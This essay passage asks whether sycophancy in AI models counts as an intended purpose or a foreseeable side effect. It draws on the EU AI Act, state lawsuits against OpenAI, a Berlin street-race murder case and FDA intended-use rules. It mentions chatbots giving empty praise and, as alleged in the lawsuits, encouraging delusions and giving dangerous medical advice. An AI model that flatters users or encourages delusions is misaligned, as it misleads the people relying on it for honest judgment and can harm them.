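The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. It separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers of those systems will have to assess the risks of both. The Act therefore distinguishes foreseeing a use from intending it.

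Flattery is better described as a risk of using the model properly, like drowsiness from a painkiller, than as a misuse or a stated purpose. A person who asks for an honest opinion of a business plan and gets empty praise has not misused the model, and developers are unlikely to list flattery as a purpose in their documents.

The Act also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the "objective" or the "effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques seriously weaken people's ability to make an informed decision and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A system that calls a dull poem brilliant would fall far short of these conditions.

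Because the ban covers effects, regulators can enforce it without proving that a company aimed to distort anyone's behaviour. The Act's introductory text confirms that the company need not have intended significant harm. This is sensible if the point is to protect people, since unplanned manipulation harms them just as much. But it means that a finding against a company under this ban would not show that its system's purpose was to manipulate.

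American states are relying on other laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to an October report by Tech Policy Press, the eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". A company can mislead its customers about a danger it never wanted, so the allegations could all be true even if encouraging delusions is no part of what ChatGPT is for.

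### From liability to function

The Berlin race shows that a verdict about a person's intention can differ from the facts about what an object was for. When a court first convicted the two drivers in 2017, it described their cars as murder weapons. But if H had crossed the junction without hitting anyone, neither he nor his car would have failed at anything, and he would have been closer to winning. His lawyers argued that a crash would defeat his purpose. He was still convicted of murder, but their argument is a very good reason to think he was not using the car to kill people.

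Legal definitions of an intended use are more relevant because they apply to products, but they depend on what regulators want to achieve. If the FDA deleted the word "solely" and decided that knowledge was always enough to establish an intended use, many drugs would acquire new intended uses without any change in the drugs or in their makers' plans. Companies can also influence the legal answer by choosing their words. A provider might design a system for a certain use and hope that customers discover it, but leave that use out of its documents to avoid the duties that come with it.

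Still, the cases count against defending premise 2 on the ground that the difference between intending an effect and knowingly accepting it is too subtle to matter outside philosophy. The Model Penal Code's drafters thought that ordinary jurors could apply this distinction, and the Supreme Court relied on a similar one in *Feeney* and again in *Cox*. German judges count some accepted effects as intended, but they too have a separate name for results that the offender was aiming at.

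Legal proceedings can also uncover evidence that outsiders would not otherwise see. The FDA's best evidence about nicotine came from the tobacco companies' own research and conduct. The lawsuits against OpenAI could likewise reveal the company's reasons for its decisions about flattery, even if the states lose.
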